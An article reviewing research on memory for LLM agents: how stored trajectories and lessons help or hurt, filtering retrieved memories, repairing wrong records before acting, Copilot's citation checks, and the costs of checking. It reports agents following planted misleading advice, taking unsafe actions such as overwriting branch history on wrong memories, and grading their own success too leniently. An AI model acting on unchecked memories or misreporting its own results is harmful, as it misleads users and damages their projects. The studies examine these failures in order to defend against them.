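The effect of file dumps and debugging traces is harder to judge. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tested four memory systems on 111 coding tasks, each chosen because earlier work in the same repository had helped a reference model solve it. Each system searched the earlier trajectories and supplied one entry. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and memory system, the agent did no better than without memory, although only one of the losses was clearly larger than chance would explain.

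In 160 of the 231 cases the researchers diagnosed as failures, the system had found relevant history, but the entry left out the fix or buried it in a raw transcript. On one task, a 334-line entry took a model from four successes in four attempts to none, while a one-line entry from another system did no harm. Many of the transcripts contained stray instructions from old tasks. Deleting those lines helped, but deleting the same number of other lines at random helped almost as much, which suggests that the main problem was length.

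Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, tested GPT-5-mini with memory entries from other kinds of coding task. Across six benchmarks, it scored 52.3% on average without memory, 53.4% with raw trajectories and 56.0% with general lessons drawn from them. Raw trajectories lowered the score on two of the six. In one case, the agent caused an error by following commands from a stored trajectory that did not suit the new task.

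These results fit the reviewers' view that debugging traces make poor entries. But raw trajectories did not lower the average score, so some traces the reviewers rejected might have helped on the right task. Kim and colleagues also found that stored advice about testing could lead an agent to rely too much on superficial checks, much as pytest banners had wrongly satisfied the verification gate.

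## Storing records and checking them at the time of use

In Kim and colleagues' tests, the agent did better with general lessons than with raw trajectories, but a stored lesson can preserve a wrong inference long after the task that produced it. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang and colleagues propose Anti-Persistence, a design intended to provide the benefit of lessons without storing any. The agent saves the trajectory and outcome of every attempt. When a new task arrives, an LLM can write guidance from similar past attempts, and the agent uses that guidance once, then discards it.

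### How an error returns without its lesson

Suppose a household agent has stored the lesson "look for the microwave in the cabinets". It searches three cabinets, finds the microwave on the counter and finishes the task. The operator later deletes the bad lesson, but the trajectory from this task remains in the store as a success that includes a cabinet search. An LLM that reads this trajectory may write the same advice again without retrieving the original lesson.

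For each new lesson, Wang and colleagues write the chance of this error reproduction as

*q* × α × η,

where *q* is the chance that the LLM's source trajectories include one made with a harmful lesson in the prompt, α is the chance that the new lesson is then harmful too, and η is the chance that the system stores it. With *q* = 0.5, α = 0.4 and η = 0.9, the result is 18%. A gate lowers η, and Anti-Persistence makes it zero because it stores no lessons.

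The evidence that errors return this way is weak. The researchers labelled a lesson harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on test tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on other test tasks. In most of six combinations of model and benchmark, lessons with a harmful ancestor were more likely to be harmful themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, because lessons about them would appear alongside failures even if the advice was good. The paper also gives no group sizes, and the researchers had not checked these figures against the original logs.

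### Four ways to use past attempts

Anti-Persistence chooses one of four modes for each task:

- In the "none" mode, the agent reads the retrieved trajectories and their outcomes directly.
- In imitation, an LLM extracts useful patterns of action from successful attempts.
- In the strategic mode, it turns successful attempts into a plan with subgoals.
- In the corrective mode, it reads failed attempts, with one success for contrast if available, and writes warnings.

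To choose, the system looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and gives each mode a score:

score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of past tasks it found and *n* is the number that used the mode. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.05 if the mode needed an extra LLM call. Closer and more recent tasks count for more in the average. The second term is a bonus that leads the system to retry modes it has seldom used.

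The next table adapts an example from the paper, in which the agent has to heat an egg and put it on the table. The success rates are invented, and the scores use the system's default penalty of 0.05.

| Mode | Past tasks | Weighted success | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Imitation | 4 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Strategic | 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
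| Corrective | 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 1.34 |

The system selects the corrective mode. The LLM reads about an agent that tried to heat a tomato it wasn't holding, one that put a potato on the table before heating it, and one that ran out of moves while searching cabinets for the microwave. It writes a warning about each mistake. After the attempt, the system stores the new trajectory and the mode's result but not the warnings.

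### Ten rounds on three benchmarks

Wang and colleagues tested the design with three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and added to its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. These are the success rates after the tenth round, averaged over three runs:

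| Model and benchmark | No memory | Trajectories | Lessons | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
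| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| Average | 40.6% | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

Anti-Persistence had the best result in seven of the nine settings. The store with both trajectories and lessons did better on ScienceWorld with Gemma. Reflexion, an older method in which the agent writes reflections on its failures, did better on ALFWorld with Gemma, scoring 98.0% against 97.3% for Anti-Persistence. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, as is Anti-Persistence's one-point lead over trajectories on WebShop with Llama.

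Another experiment isolates the effect of discarding the guidance. The agent wrote guidance for each task as before, but one version also stored it for later tasks. On ALFWorld with Llama, storing the guidance reduced the success rate from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below that of the agent without memory. The losses in the other three settings tested were 12.3, 6.7 and 3.3 points.

On WebShop with Qwen, having GPT-5.5 vet each new lesson before storage raised the success rate of a lesson store from 38.7% to 46.0%, still below Anti-Persistence's 56.0%. Anti-Persistence's success rate fell to 44.0% when the researchers added the vetted lessons to it. They report only overall rates for this comparison, so its uncertainty is unknown.

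The advantage over plain trajectories may also depend on the settings. For Qwen on WebShop, the researchers tried other values for the number of trajectories retrieved, the number of past tasks used to choose a mode, and the weight given to recent results. The success rate ranged from 44.7% to 50.0%, below the 50.7% the agent achieved with trajectories alone. On ALFWorld, every alternative setting still beat trajectories alone. If the researchers chose the default settings after seeing the test results, the WebShop figure for those defaults is probably too favourable.

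Anti-Persistence used an average of 9.3 LLM calls per task, including calls to write guidance, compared with 9.5 for trajectories, 10.2 for lessons and 9.5 for both together. It used the fewest calls of the four in only one setting, ALFWorld with Llama, and excluding that setting, it used slightly more than trajectories. A low count can also mean that the agent gave up early. With both trajectories and lessons, Llama made 1.15 calls per ScienceWorld task and succeeded on only 7.2% of tasks.

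### Why these results don't vindicate add-all

Anti-Persistence saves every trajectory with its outcome, which the benchmark supplies, and filters the trajectories by quality after storage. Imitation and the strategic mode use only successes, while the corrective mode presents failures as mistakes to avoid. This filtering distinguishes the system from the add-all policy, which made Xiong and colleagues' health-record and driving agents perform worse than they did with a fixed store.

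An agent without a benchmark would need another way to tell whether its tasks succeeded. If it failed half its tasks and graded itself as leniently as Asadolahi and colleagues' database agent did, about 46% of its recorded successes would be failures, and it would imitate them as good examples.

Even an accurate outcome describes only the attempt as a whole. In the microwave example, the cabinet search is part of a successful trajectory, so an LLM looking for good habits could copy it. Temporary guidance can leave similar traces because it shapes the trajectory that the agent stores. Anti-Persistence therefore stops a lesson from returning directly, but the lesson can still return through the stored trajectory. The agent also loses the benefit of keeping a reliable lesson, because it has to work the lesson out again each time.

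### Controlling which entries reach the prompt

A bad entry in the store does no harm until the agent retrieves it, but agents often follow it once it is in the prompt. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave five models plausible but wrong advice on web-browsing tasks chosen for their sensitivity to memory. When the advice was visible at every step, the models followed it on their first move in 63% to 72% of tasks. Qwen3.5-27B succeeded on 23.5% of the tasks where it followed the advice, compared with 49.0% of the same tasks without memory. The weakest model's success rate fell by only two points, mainly because it was already low without memory.

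Filtering memories by relevance is a poor defence against misleading ones, which are often on topic. In the same paper, memory helped Qwen3.5-27B slightly, but hurt it slightly when closer matches were required.

*What to Admit and How to Present* tests a filter that takes into account how an entry bears on the current question. Suppose an assistant remembers that a user has owned bitcoin since 2013. If the user asks how to buy bitcoin, the assistant can probably skip a basic introduction. If the user asks what to invest in, the memory is background, not evidence that bitcoin is a good choice. A filter applied when the memory is stored can't make this distinction because the user hasn't asked the question yet.

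For every question, an LLM reads all the retrieved memories in a single call and describes each one, including whether it is a preference or a factual claim and whom it concerns. Fixed rules then decide whether the memory enters the prompt and what the assistant may use it for. One version evaluates whole entries, while the other splits them first. For example, it splits "I prefer brand A because its battery lasts longest" into a preference, which may be useful, and a claim about batteries, which may be false.

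The researchers compared both versions against a relevance filter and an assistant that received every retrieved memory. Each row shows failure rates on 300 test questions, and another model judged the answers.

| Failure | Every memory | Relevance filter | Whole entries | Split entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preference distorts a factual answer | 45.2% | 45.5% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| A preference influences an unrelated matter | 33.3% | 22.7% | 27.0% | 25.3% |
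| A memory overrides contrary evidence | 91.7% | 85.7% | 85.0% | 84.0% |
| The assistant ignores a useful preference | 14.7% | 22.7% | 22.3% | 20.0% |
| All four | 46.2% | 44.1% | 39.5% | 37.4% |

The largest gain was on factual questions, where splitting entries raised accuracy from 56.2% to 75.9%. The assistant scored 75.3% on these questions without any memory, so the filter did little more than undo the harm from memory. Part of this gain came from choosing the right entries. With the same number of memories in each prompt, the split-entry version had a failure rate of 23.3% on factual questions, compared with 31.7% for entries chosen at random and 44.3% for the most relevant ones.

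With either version, the assistant still followed the memory at least 84% of the time when memory and evidence conflicted. Both versions also made it ignore useful preferences more often. The split-entry version missed the target the researchers had set in advance. It reduced failures overall by 8.8 points, short of the required 10, and accuracy on personalised tasks fell by 6.0 points, more than the 3-point loss allowed on any task.

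### Repairing an entry before the agent acts

An agent that can inspect its surroundings can do more than leave a doubtful entry out. *StateWise* checks the memories behind a proposed action and corrects them before the agent acts. For example, a coding agent may remember that a branch of a project is unprotected and propose to overwrite its history. The check would proceed as follows:

1. The system removes or changes one remembered record at a time and asks the agent to plan again. If the plan changes, the action depends on that record.
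2. It checks the record's source, age and scope. If these don't settle the matter, it looks at the current project without altering it. If the question concerns the developer's wishes, it asks the developer.
3. It replaces a wrong record, keeping the old one and the evidence for the change.
4. The agent plans again from the corrected memory. A separate check then allows the action or stops it.

In this case, the system finds that the branch is now protected, and the agent proposes its changes for review instead.

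The 150 test cases, run with GPT-5.6 Sol, included 25 where the right decision was to stop.

| Relevant record | Correct and safe | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

StateWise did better with a wrong record than the ordinary agent did with a correct one, so its advantage can't come from repairing records alone. Asking the developer and planning a second time may also have helped. On a separate set of 150 cases with wrong records, StateWise reached 88.7%. An agent told to inspect the project and refresh its information reached 42.0%, and it refreshed anything in only 105 cases.

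Repairs also helped with later tasks. In 32 sequences of four tasks, the researchers cleared everything except memory between tasks. After StateWise had the chance to repair the record in the first task, the agent completed 92.7% of later tasks correctly and safely, compared with 1.0% when the wrong record stayed in place.

The tests favour this method in some respects. Each wrong record contained a planted error, a program stood in for the developer, and the researchers supplied a suitable way to check each kind of fact. But a lesson such as "customers prefer short replies" can't be checked against a file or setting. The paper also defines measures of cost but reports no figures for them, although replanning for each suspect record could require many extra LLM calls.

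### Checks in GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, is designed to check its memory entries when it uses them. Its agents store facts about a project with citations to the lines of code that support them (GitHub, 2026). For example, an agent might record that a version number must match in three files and cite all three. Before another agent applies the fact, it is instructed to read the cited lines. It should then store a correction if the code contradicts the fact, or store the fact again to renew its date if it still holds.

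GitHub considered a separate service to clean up the store in the background. It decided against this because of the engineering work and LLM costs, and because agents would still need to reconcile stored facts with code that had changed. Reading a few cited lines added no significant delay in GitHub's tests.

To test the checks, GitHub planted facts that contradicted the code, with citations to irrelevant or missing lines. It reports that the agents found the contradictions and corrected the entries in every case, but it doesn't say how many cases it tried. These errors were also easy to expose, whereas a wrong generalisation supported by real code would be harder to catch. For example, the three version numbers might match today even if no rule requires it.

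In trials, developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not. For code review, positive feedback rose from 75% to 77% with memory. Both trials compared a complete memory system with none, so they don't measure what the checks contribute.

GitHub first offered the service as an option, then switched it on by default for individual subscribers in March (GitHub, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). According to GitHub's documentation, agents use only validated facts about a project. However, the published design relies on an instruction in the prompt, and the StateWise comparison suggests that agents don't always follow such instructions. Copilot checks a user's personal preferences less strictly, using its "best judgment" about whether a preference still applies.

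Copilot deletes entries that go unused for 28 days, and successful validation can restart the 28-day period. According to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, an agent can also upvote a fact it has verified, or downvote an outdated one and store a replacement. An entry that agents keep approving by mistake could therefore remain stored indefinitely.

### The cost of checking at writing and at use

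A check at writing costs the same however often the agent uses the entry, while a check at use costs nothing until the agent retrieves it. Let *w* be the cost of checking an entry once at writing, *u* the cost of each check at use and *k* the average number of uses per stored entry. The two policies cost the same when

*w* = *k* × *u*, or *k* = *w* / *u*.

If the two checks take the same work, they break even when the average number of uses per entry, *k*, is one. This average must include entries that the agent never retrieves. If nine entries in ten go unused and the tenth serves five tasks, *k* is 0.5, and checking at use takes less work. Low averages are plausible, since Xiong and colleagues could delete most of their agents' entries for lack of use.

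Figures reported for earlier systems give very different break-even points between checking a record once at writing and checking it at every use. ConsistencyGate takes about 300 milliseconds to rate a fact five times and about 25 for its faster check, so after 12 uses, doing the five ratings once at writing takes less total time than running the faster check at each use. Testing one skill on VaG's 14 tasks takes about 11 million tokens. If a check at use took 2,000 tokens, the agent would have to use the skill more than 5,500 times before testing at writing used fewer tokens.

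Some checks are fast enough to run both when a record is stored and when it is used. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a system that signs each entry and verifies the signature at retrieval. Writing an entry takes 214 microseconds and verifying one takes 82. Even with eight entries, the whole process takes less than a millisecond, while an LLM call typically takes at least 100 milliseconds. But a valid signature establishes only where an entry came from and that nobody has altered it, so an agent's honest mistake would pass the check.

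Checking at the time of use can also catch changes made since the agent wrote the entry. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tests an agent with a memory derived from a record dated day 31. A new record replaces the old one on day 68, and the agent makes its decision on day 79. A check on day 31 could not have found this change. The memory looks the same whether or not its source is out of date, so the agent can discover the change only by using one of a limited number of requests to the archive.

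The harm done by errors therefore belongs in the calculation. Let *L* be the cost of acting on a bad entry and *d* the share of uses in which a check at use would prevent an error that a check at writing would miss. The break-even point becomes

*k* = *w* / (*u* − *d* × *L*).

For example, suppose a check costs 3 cents at writing and 1 cent at each use, and checking at use prevents one extra error in every hundred uses. If errors cost nothing, the break-even point is three uses. If an error costs 50 cents, it rises to six uses. At one dollar or more there is no break-even point, because each check at use saves at least as much as it costs.

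*L* depends on what the agent is about to do. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) argues that an agent can't decide whether to verify a memory from the memory alone, because the same entry may support both a low-stakes action and a high-stakes one. For example, an agent might use a remembered address without checking it when drafting a letter, but confirm it before shipping a parcel. The paper also points out that a check has no value if its result couldn't change what the agent does.

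The formula leaves out the feedback loop. If the agent only ignores a bad entry after checking it, the entry stays in the store, and the agent must reject it again each time a search returns it. The bad entry also takes up a place in the search results that a good entry could have filled. StateWise and Copilot avoid both problems by writing the correction back to the store, but that correction is a new entry, and a mistaken one could replace a correct fact.
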